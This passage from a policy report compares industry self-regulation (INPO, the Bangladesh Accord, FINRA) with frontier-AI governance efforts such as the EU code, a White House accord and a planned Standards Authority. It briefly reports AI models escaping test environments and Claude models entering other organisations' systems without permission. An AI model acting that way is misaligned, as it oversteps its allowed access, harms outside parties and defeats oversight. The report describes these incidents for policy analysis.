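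The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the utilities own, can read INPO's assessments and charges less for sites with top ratings. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its cover. No utility had tried this, and INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) notes that INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

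INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, as GNI does, but it meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. Confidentiality is much less of a weakness when a regulator and an insurer can find out what they need to know.

INPO could also afford good inspectors. It matched industry salaries, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, nearly $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. It doesn't lobby for nuclear power. The National Commission thought this mattered because the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards for oil drilling and lobbied against regulation. An industry representative told the commission that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". Responsible Care has a similar problem, since the body that runs it is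 also the chemical industry's lobby.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the usual example of INPO's power. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The inspectors came back repeatedly and wrote increasingly stern letters to the owner, Philadelphia Electric. According to the National Commission, these concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down.

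The NRC's own papers give a different account. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, explains that the NRC issued the order on 31 March 1987 after confirming information early in its own investigation. The NRC's chairman also attributed the order to that investigation's findings that control room operators were pervasively inattentive and managers had failed to correct them. INPO may have contributed, but it had known about the problems for more than two years without getting them fixed.

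INPO was more effective once the plant had closed. An industry panel it convened condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan to restart the reactors. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board about what he called "serious" performance problems. The company forwarded the letter to the NRC, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues (Austin 1988). Several top executives nevertheless lost their jobs. That September, the NRC (1988) fined the company and described the fine as the largest it had ever imposed on a utility. Peer pressure helped to remove the managers, but the public regulator had to stop the reactors first.

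US nuclear plants have improved since INPO's founding. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a given year. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The figures come from INPO, and there are no non-members to compare with because every US operator has belonged since the beginning. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and operators had a financial reason to improve, since a plant that runs without interruption earns more money. INPO and the NRC both missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO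 calls this a defining moment for the industry.

INPO's position also depends on everyone in the industry belonging to it. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place acknowledged that INPO had hardly communicated with some of the companies designing new reactors, many of them very small ones. These companies did not live through Three Mile Island, but the next accident would probably hurt them as much as it would hurt the old utilities.

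### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 200 brands and retailers eventually joined, and the agreement covered more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions.

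The Accord was a contract, so the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration for breaking it. Engineers working for the Accord inspected each factory, published their findings and set deadlines for repairs. If the owner refused to make the repairs, every brand that had signed had to stop buying from that factory. In return, brands had to negotiate terms that made it financially feasible for the owner to pay for the work. Without that duty, a brand could have demanded a new fire exit while also demanding a lower price per shirt.

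At Ali Enterprises in Karachi, nobody could enforce the certificate on the workers' behalf. Under the Accord, by contrast, a brand could not quietly ignore a report that the other brands and the public could read.

In 2016 the unions filed claims against two brands, alleging that the brands had not made their suppliers meet the deadlines and had not negotiated terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs (Just Style's *Record settlement reached in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*). The first brand settled in December 2017. The second settled a month later for $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs and $300,000 for a fund to support workers. The Permanent Court of Arbitration closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands had met the settlement terms (The Independent (Bangladesh)'s *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (2018)).

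The money came to no more than about $13,000 per factory, which would cover only a small part of the cost of a sprinkler system. The Financial Express' *Global apparel brand agrees to fix B'desh factory flaws* (2018) says it was for more than 150 factories, and the Maquila Solidarity Network's *International brand to pay $2.3 million to fix safety hazards* (2018) says over 200. The settlements also kept both brands' names secret, so neither lost customers over them. The cases probably mattered more because they showed the other signatories that the contract was enforceable.

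There is some evidence that the claims sped up repairs. IndustriALL reported that one factory supplying the second brand had fixed about half of its hazards by October 2016 and more than 90% a year later, but many of the brand's other suppliers were still near 50%. Across all the factories, the share of hazards corrected rose from 33% in 2015 to 84% by early 2018, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Settlement Reached in Groundbreaking Bangladesh Accord Arbitration*. The consortium, a campaign group that had signed the Accord as a witness, attributes much of the rise to the enforcement cases. But the figure would have risen anyway as factories finished slow building work.

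A rival scheme makes it harder to tell how much of the Accord's success came from unions' power to take companies to arbitration. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies refused to sign the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance also inspected factories and cut off those that would not make repairs, but unions did not help run it and could not take its member companies to arbitration. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. That doesn't show that it did better than the Accord, because it covered fewer factories and the figure was self-reported. It does suggest that many large buyers can get a lot of repairs done by jointly threatening to stop buying, even if unions can't take them to arbitration.

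The Accord's biggest setback came from the Bangladeshi state. In 2018 a court ordered it to close its Dhaka office. Under a compromise reached the following year, it handed its work there to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council. Factory owners, who had no seat on the Accord's governing committee, now hold six of the council's 18 seats, according to the International Accord. Brands and unions hold six each. The brands are still bound by a separate agreement with the unions.

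Inspections have continued. By 30 June 2026, thirteen years after Rana Plaza, the RMG Sustainability Council (2026) had verified repairs for 81% of 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories, leaving nearly 30,000 without a verified repair. This doesn't mean that safety has slipped since 2018, because the council changed its method of calculation in 2026 and inspectors found more than a third of the hazards after their initial visits.

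These figures count repairs, not lives saved. Fire doors are good evidence that a building is safer. Bangladesh has had no collapse on the scale of Rana Plaza since, but disasters of that size were rare before the Accord too, so their absence doesn't show that the Accord prevented one.

### FINRA

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms and their roughly 600,000 brokers. It was formed in 2007 from two older self-regulatory bodies, and its system dates to a 1938 law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, so a firm that leaves generally has to stop selling them. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

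The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. The SEC must approve most new FINRA rules and can change existing ones. A firm or broker punished by FINRA can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, although the industry funds it through fees and fines. Some plans for an AI body borrow from this model (see below).

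FINRA uses its powers regularly. In 2018, for example, it expelled 16 firms, barred 386 people and imposed fines of $61 million. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers $12.6 million, at the time the largest penalty in FINRA's history. FINRA found that Robinhood had given customers misleading information and had let some trade options when they should not have qualified. No other private body discussed so far punishes its members on a similar scale.

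Even so, FINRA fails to prevent a lot of misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records to follow every US financial adviser registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled complaint over unsuitable investments or a regulator's penalty. At some of the largest firms, the share was more than 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

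Employers did punish misconduct, and about half of the advisers who committed it lost their jobs. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with bad records. These firms tended to serve customers who knew less about finance. FINRA could have barred more of these advisers but did not. It has since targeted the firms instead. Under a rule that took effect in 2022, it can require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside for future claims.

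The study shows that compulsory membership and the power to expel people aren't enough if the body expels few repeat offenders. It doesn't show that FINRA fails to reduce misconduct. Brokers can't opt out, so there are no similar brokers without FINRA to compare them with, and many of the offences are on record only because FINRA requires firms to report them.

FINRA's power to expel firms is also being challenged in court. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered that Alpine Securities, a small broker in Utah, be expelled, partly for charging customers a $5,000 monthly account fee. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of defying an order to stop and began a faster procedure to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that a private company could not constitutionally exercise so much government power.

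In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine in the fast procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a brokerage that has to close while it waits for that review may never reopen. The court did not stop FINRA's case against Alpine or rule that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left the ruling in place.

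The decision weakens FINRA less than it might seem, since the SEC already reviewed expulsions on appeal. It mainly changes the timing, although delaying an expulsion by months can matter if the firm is taking customers' money in the meantime. The case also shows a drawback of relying on government power. If the law makes membership compulsory, courts will want a public official to make the final decision before a private body puts a company out of business.

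### Comparing the four

| Body | Who must join | Who checks | Who punishes | What leaving costs | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Members of the trade association | At first the companies themselves, since 2005 outside auditors | The association, which had expelled nobody by 2000 | Little beyond membership | Members cut emissions no faster than others; possibly fewer accidents |
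| INPO | No legal duty, but every US operator belongs | Inspectors and peers from other utilities | Fellow chief executives and the insurer, with the NRC behind them | Probably insurance cover | Large improvement, but no non-members to compare with |
| Bangladesh Accord | Nobody, but signing is binding | Independent engineers, who publish their findings | Arbitrators for brands, loss of buyers for factories | For a factory, all the signatories' orders | 84% of hazards corrected by 2018; a rival scheme reported 93% |
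| FINRA | Nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public | FINRA's examiners | FINRA, under the SEC | The right to do business | Frequent penalties, but many repeat offenders |

Private regulation probably works better when members have more to lose by disobeying, but the apparent pattern in the table is weak evidence for this. The cases were picked because their leverage differs, and they differ in many other ways too. INPO had a few dozen members whose prices the government largely regulated, so one utility seldom gained customers by cutting corners on safety. FINRA has thousands of members who compete for the same investors.

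The results also can't be compared across schemes, because emissions, emergency shutdowns, repaired fire exits and brokers' disciplinary records have no common scale. Only Responsible Care had enough non-members for a proper comparison with members. This is partly because the more leverage a scheme has, the fewer companies stay outside it, and a scheme that everyone has to join leaves no comparison group. Researchers will therefore tend to have their best evidence on the weakest schemes, which may have a poor reputation partly because they are easier to test.

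The history of each case is more informative than the ranking. Problems at Peach Bottom persisted despite INPO's warnings until the NRC closed the plant. Adding outside audits to Responsible Care without new penalties made no noticeable difference. King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with INPO and concluded that a scheme may need "informed outsiders" who can impose sanctions.

The National Commission's report describes another example. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks join a voluntary programme under which they largely assessed their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, after the collapse of Bear Stearns, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Although the SEC was a powerful regulator, the banks could choose whether to take part and did most of the checking themselves.

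## Which AI bodies and agreements exist, and what can they enforce?

Under most agreements on frontier AI, companies choose whether to take part and do most of the checking themselves, as investment banks did under the SEC's failed programme. The main exception is the European Union's code of practice, because a law with large fines backs it. In the United States, six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that now has deadlines but no penalties. Three of the six reportedly plan to set up a standards body that would work without government oversight.

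### The first AI bodies

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in 2016, and more than 100 universities, campaign groups and companies have since joined. Non-profit groups sit on its board alongside companies, so it fits the definition of a multistakeholder body better than the other AI bodies and agreements described here. It publishes guidance on subjects such as labelling AI-made images, but members don't have to follow it and nobody audits them.

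Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership in October 2020. It said it had not found that the partnership changed the attitudes of member companies or led them to consult campaigners systematically. It had also come to favour a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, a position unlikely to win support in a body whose members included companies selling the technology. That assessment is one former member's opinion, but it is roughly what one would expect of a body with no leverage over its members.

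Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Only developers can be members. They share information about threats and testing methods, and pay for some safety research. The forum could work well for coordination problems, since every developer gains from hearing about a new way to trick models into giving dangerous answers, but it has no power to stop a member from releasing a model.

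Governments have also collected promises from developers. In 2023 and 2024 the Biden administration persuaded 16 companies to commit to measures such as outside testing and protecting their models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored the companies on what they had disclosed about keeping these promises. The average score was about 50%, though OpenAI scored 83%. Like the rankings of Ranking Digital Rights, these scores measure only disclosure. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

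### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Because these duties are broad, the Act provides for a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them.

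Nearly a thousand developers, academics, copyright holders, campaign groups and others took part in the drafting, which began in September 2024. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The chairs wrote the text. Participants could comment on three drafts but had no vote, so the process was closer to a consultation than to decision-making at FSC, where members can vote down a proposal.

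In April 2025, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model providers had better access than other participants. They reported that the chairs had held special workshops for the providers, while the others were mostly limited to written comments and online meetings where they could vote for one another's questions. There was a reasonable case for some separate meetings, since only the developers knew how their testing worked, but they also had the most to gain from a weak code.

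Some evidence suggests that the text moved in the companies' favour. The second draft required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the third made assessing it optional. A convincing case for capture would need changes like this, but nobody has shown that company pressure caused it, and some safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on catastrophic risks. The final version, published in July 2025, was strict enough that one of the largest developers rejected it.

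Under the safety chapter, a developer must write a risk framework, test its most capable models before release and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. If a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must file a first report within two days.

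About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required. The leading Chinese developers had not signed either.

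Meta is still bound by the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Any company that skips the required risk assessment for a powerful new model breaks the Act, and the AI Office can pursue it whether or not it has signed. A signatory can normally show that it complies by pointing to the code, while other companies have to persuade the AI Office that their own methods are good enough. The Commission has also indicated that it may ask non-signatories for more information, and it can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

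For the first year, the AI Office mostly had to rely on cooperation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so its maximum fine would be around $5 billion, far more than the $57 million FINRA fined Robinhood. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

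These powers are only a few months old, so it is too soon to judge how firmly the Commission will use them. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Still, the code is backed by government enforcement, unlike the American agreements below.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a document with one page of text and one of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signing followed several incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

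The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
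3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that someone acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Its text leaves open the possibility of later "laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Trump's adviser David Sacks seem to disagree about how much the accord settles. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (both quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

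Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly pitched the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Meta, which had rejected the EU's code, thus apparently wrote the American alternative. That is a good reason to check closely what the accord leaves out, though it doesn't by itself show that the accord is weak, and Meta did accept outside auditors.

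### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord's largest omission concerns the outside assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may do the assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from formal qualifications for assessors, but the criticism is correct.

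The term "external auditor" can describe specialists who get months of access to a developer's models and training records and can publish what they find. It can equally describe consultants hired to confirm, in a confidential report, that the controls they designed for a developer exist. The accord also treats "auditor" and "evaluator" as interchangeable, although an auditor checks whether a company follows stated rules and an evaluator tests what a model can do. Desai argues that a proper assessment needs both kinds of expertise.

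The companies also choose and pay whoever does the work, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Gujarat at least had written rules for its auditors, but many of the readings they reported were still false.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the White House's AI task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

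| Deadline | What each company will do | What is left open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much authority the team has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | How long the roadmap may run |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
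| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet, or finds a breach |

It is slightly odd that companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards to audit against. The standards are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. An auditor could then truthfully report that a company meets its standards even if they are very low. Outside certification of Responsible Care had the same problem.

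News reports disagree about whether the dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding", whereas Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. Stan's description seems more accurate, since LaCasse also notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a date. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said the companies "committed" to some steps and "will aim" for the board meeting.

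The task force could still pressure the companies. Trump had first suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but he instead set up a task force of government officials, formally called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who knows how the government supervises FINRA because he headed the SEC in Trump's first term. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A company might well take that seriously, because the government has other ways to hurt it (see below). But the accord doesn't specify which failures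 would count or who would decide.

### From a federal watchdog to an industry one

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of a more ambitious idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed an American body that would test the most powerful models before release. A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the body would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Companies would provide most of the funding, because Hassabis thought the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power. The federal government would oversee it, as the SEC oversees FINRA.

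OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised the proposal. The government was already working on something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

The companies had a practical reason to want a permanent body. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought these interventions were excessive. A permanent body with published tests would at least be more predictable, and the companies would have a say in the tests. This helps explain why companies that normally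 compete fiercely agreed so quickly, though it doesn't mean their concern for safety was insincere.

The federal version then stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by Li Jia of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises reporting on this by the technology publication The Information. According to people familiar with the matter, the White House had drafted an executive order to set up a joint public and private body, but progress stopped after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

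The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* dates discussions between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

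| Point | How firmly it is known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body | OpenAI confirmed it on 15 September |
| The idea comes from Hassabis's proposal and the FINRA model | OpenAI confirmed it |
| The name, the launch date and the lack of government oversight | Reported from anonymous sources; the name is tentative |
| The body's tasks | Reported from anonymous sources |
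| Candidates to lead it | Reported, but the companies had not approached all of them |
| Who can join | Undecided, according to the same reports |
| What happens to a company that breaks the rules | Not set out |

### What the Standards Authority would do

The authority would reportedly support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also work out what developers' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, which could help with promises as loose as those made in Seoul.

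That last task would fill the main gap in the White House accord, but perhaps too late for the first audits, because signatories must hire auditors by 31 December and the authority may not exist by then. Three of the six signatories, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, are not among the authority's reported founders, so they might not accept its list of approved auditors.

The founders have not settled whether the authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work. According to Li, some members of the group planning the authority think the center lacks the resources to keep up and want to add to its tests. It is unclear how the two would divide the work.

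It is also unclear whom the authority would cover. It would set the criteria for which models need evaluation. The planners do not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models (which anyone can download and run) in the first round, but could include them later if their models became capable enough. The authority might therefore start by covering mainly the companies that founded it. These probably include some of the developers most willing to accept testing, so their good results would be weak evidence that the authority had improved anything.

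The reported candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser include former officials from both parties, such as Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, Joe Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, is among the possible scientific advisers. These well-known people might be willing to criticise the companies in public, but good appointments don't determine who can remove the leaders, who sets their budget or what they can do if a company ignores them.

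FINRA is a slightly misleading model for this version of the plan, because most brokerage firms can't legally leave FINRA and stay in business. Without a similar law, a developer could presumably leave the authority after an unwelcome test result and keep selling its model. The authority would then have less leverage than INPO. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the authority's enforcement powers remain undefined, so the founders could still give it some by contract.

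### A cartel or a talking shop?

Critics object to the plan for nearly opposite reasons. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the largest companies deciding what they are and who can take part (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Li describes a similar worry that the authority could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models.

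Others think it would do too little. Bill Gates has said self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

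Which group is right depends mostly on whether anyone outside the authority comes to rely on its approval. If no customer, insurer or government asks for it, the authority can do little to keep Cohere out of the market or to restrain its own founders. If large customers start to insist on it, the benefits become larger and Gomez's concern more serious. The founders would have written the tests, and a costly set is a small expense for Google but a large one for a start-up.

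Gomez's charge is harder to dismiss when it comes to delays. A safety body may sometimes need its members to hold back a product, and an agreement between competitors to do that looks a lot like what antitrust law forbids. The delay could be justified, but the companies are badly placed to decide that themselves. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, so brokers don't have the final say on whether a restriction serves the public. Hassabis's original proposal provided for such a check, but the reported version has dropped it.

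### Paris and Dumfries House

Two further agreements followed in late 2026. One was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

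The Dumfries House Principles came from a meeting hosted by King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises conferences on British and American relations, drafted them. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles commit developers to keeping humans in control and to building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they bind anyone. They are so broad that a company would rarely have to admit to breaking one.

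### Who does which job

Only the EU's arrangement covers all four jobs described at the start. The entries for the Standards Authority are provisional because they are based on reports of a plan.

| Body or agreement | Sets rules | Checks | Settles disputes | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Guidance only | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum | Shared methods and guidance | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
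| EU code of practice, with the AI Act | Expert chairs wrote the code; the Act sets the duties | AI Office, and outside evaluators for some models | EU courts | The Commission, with fines or removal from the market |
| White House accord | Four layers; companies write the detailed standards | Internal teams, board committees and auditors that each company hires | Nobody | Nobody named |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Testing, incident reports and auditor qualifications | Approved auditors, and possibly its own testers | Not set out | Not set out |
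| Paris Call | Broad promises | Outside testers "where appropriate" | Nobody | Nobody |
| Dumfries House Principles | Ten principles | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

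## What could force a frontier developer to obey such a body?

A frontier developer that ignored an industry safety body today would probably lose very little. No group of buyers insists on safety certificates for AI models the way B&Q and other retailers did for timber, and no private body controls anything as indispensable as the internet's root zone. Customers, suppliers, insurers and investors could each put some pressure on a developer, but most of them gain when it grows quickly. The law looks like stronger leverage. Illinois has passed an act requiring yearly outside audits, and several bills in Congress would let the government block a model.

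### Customers

Large companies could refuse to buy models that an approved evaluator had not tested. A similar tactic worked for timber, partly because a retailer could get similar planks from another supplier. A bank that has built its software around one developer's model can't switch as easily, and may not want to if the untested model is better.

The bank also bears only some of the risk. It has good reason to demand tests of whether a model leaks its clients' data, but much less to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Timber retailers did not bear the harm of deforestation either, but acted because protesters embarrassed them. Campaigners could try the same with AI, but the model a bank uses is mostly invisible to customers, unlike the wood in a table.

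Governments have more reason to care about public safety, and could buy only from certified developers. But their contracts are small compared with developers' revenue. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, while OpenAI alone reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion that year. Governments may also use their buying power to get weaker safeguards. In early 2026 the same department moved to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

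### Chips and cloud computing

Chip and cloud suppliers have the closest thing to ICANN's power. A developer can't train a frontier model without a huge number of specialised chips, most of which come from Nvidia. But Nvidia has little reason to turn away a customer, and its chief executive has opposed new AI rules. The big cloud companies also profit from their customers' success. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Google trains its own models on its own chips. These suppliers would probably cut off a developer only if a government told them to.

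Governments have mostly used control over chips to hold back other countries. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) gives US export controls some credit for slowing China's AI industry, but he describes smuggling and argues that the controls pushed China to invest in its own chips. He is sceptical about using chips to police American developers. Chips could in principle check the computations they run for signs of misuse, but he argues that this would put a government-mandated security hole in all frontier AI hardware. He is more hopeful about offering faster permits to data centres that meet strict cybersecurity rules. That would help protect models from theft, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

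### Insurers and investors

US nuclear utilities risk losing their insurance if they leave INPO. A rich AI company can more easily go without insurance. Insurers would also struggle to price its coverage because they have no history of claims against AI developers for catastrophes, which several of the proposals below define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

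Ball describes how US courts made it easier to sue manufacturers, and by the 1980s makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment often could not afford insurance or get it at all. Insurers facing similar uncertainty about AI might exclude catastrophes from their policies, which would be easier than inspecting developers. They would have more leverage if the law required developers to carry insurance.

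Investors could refuse to fund a developer that failed an audit. Shareholder pressure probably helped persuade Apple to publish a human rights policy, but publishing a policy costs far less than delaying a profitable model. Cautious shareholders at Meta would also need Zuckerberg's support, because he controls most of the votes.

### Lawsuits

Ball argues that tort law, which covers compensation for injury and damage, almost certainly already applies to AI developers for at least some harms. He accepts that a developer should probably pay if its model escapes from a test environment and defrauds people.

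He objects to making developers pay when a customer misuses a model. He argues that AI will be as basic to the economy as the telephone, and someone cheated over the phone can't sue the phone company. Courts often ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. Lawyers would also tend to sue the richest company instead of the most culpable one. His example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had caused harm with it, Anthropic would have been the easiest target.

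The phone comparison is weaker than it looks. A model can teach its users chemistry, which a phone company doesn't do for its callers, and the developer has a large say in what the model will help people do. Ball's own list of safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and resisting attempts to trick a model, and he says that only the developer could take primary responsibility for them. His practical objections are more convincing. Most tort cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so they set few precedents, and only about half of the compensation reaches victims.

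The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, would give a developer's other duties consequences. It also considers liability the hardest part to define. But victims can sue only after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth. The threat of lawsuits is therefore probably more useful against fraud and hacking than against catastrophes.

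### Legal protection in exchange for audits

Ball wants to use developers' fear of lawsuits to get them to accept private oversight. His plan has five main steps:

1. A legislature sets up a government commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which certifies that it meets the body's published standards and audits it every year.
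3. A certified developer gets protection from tort lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
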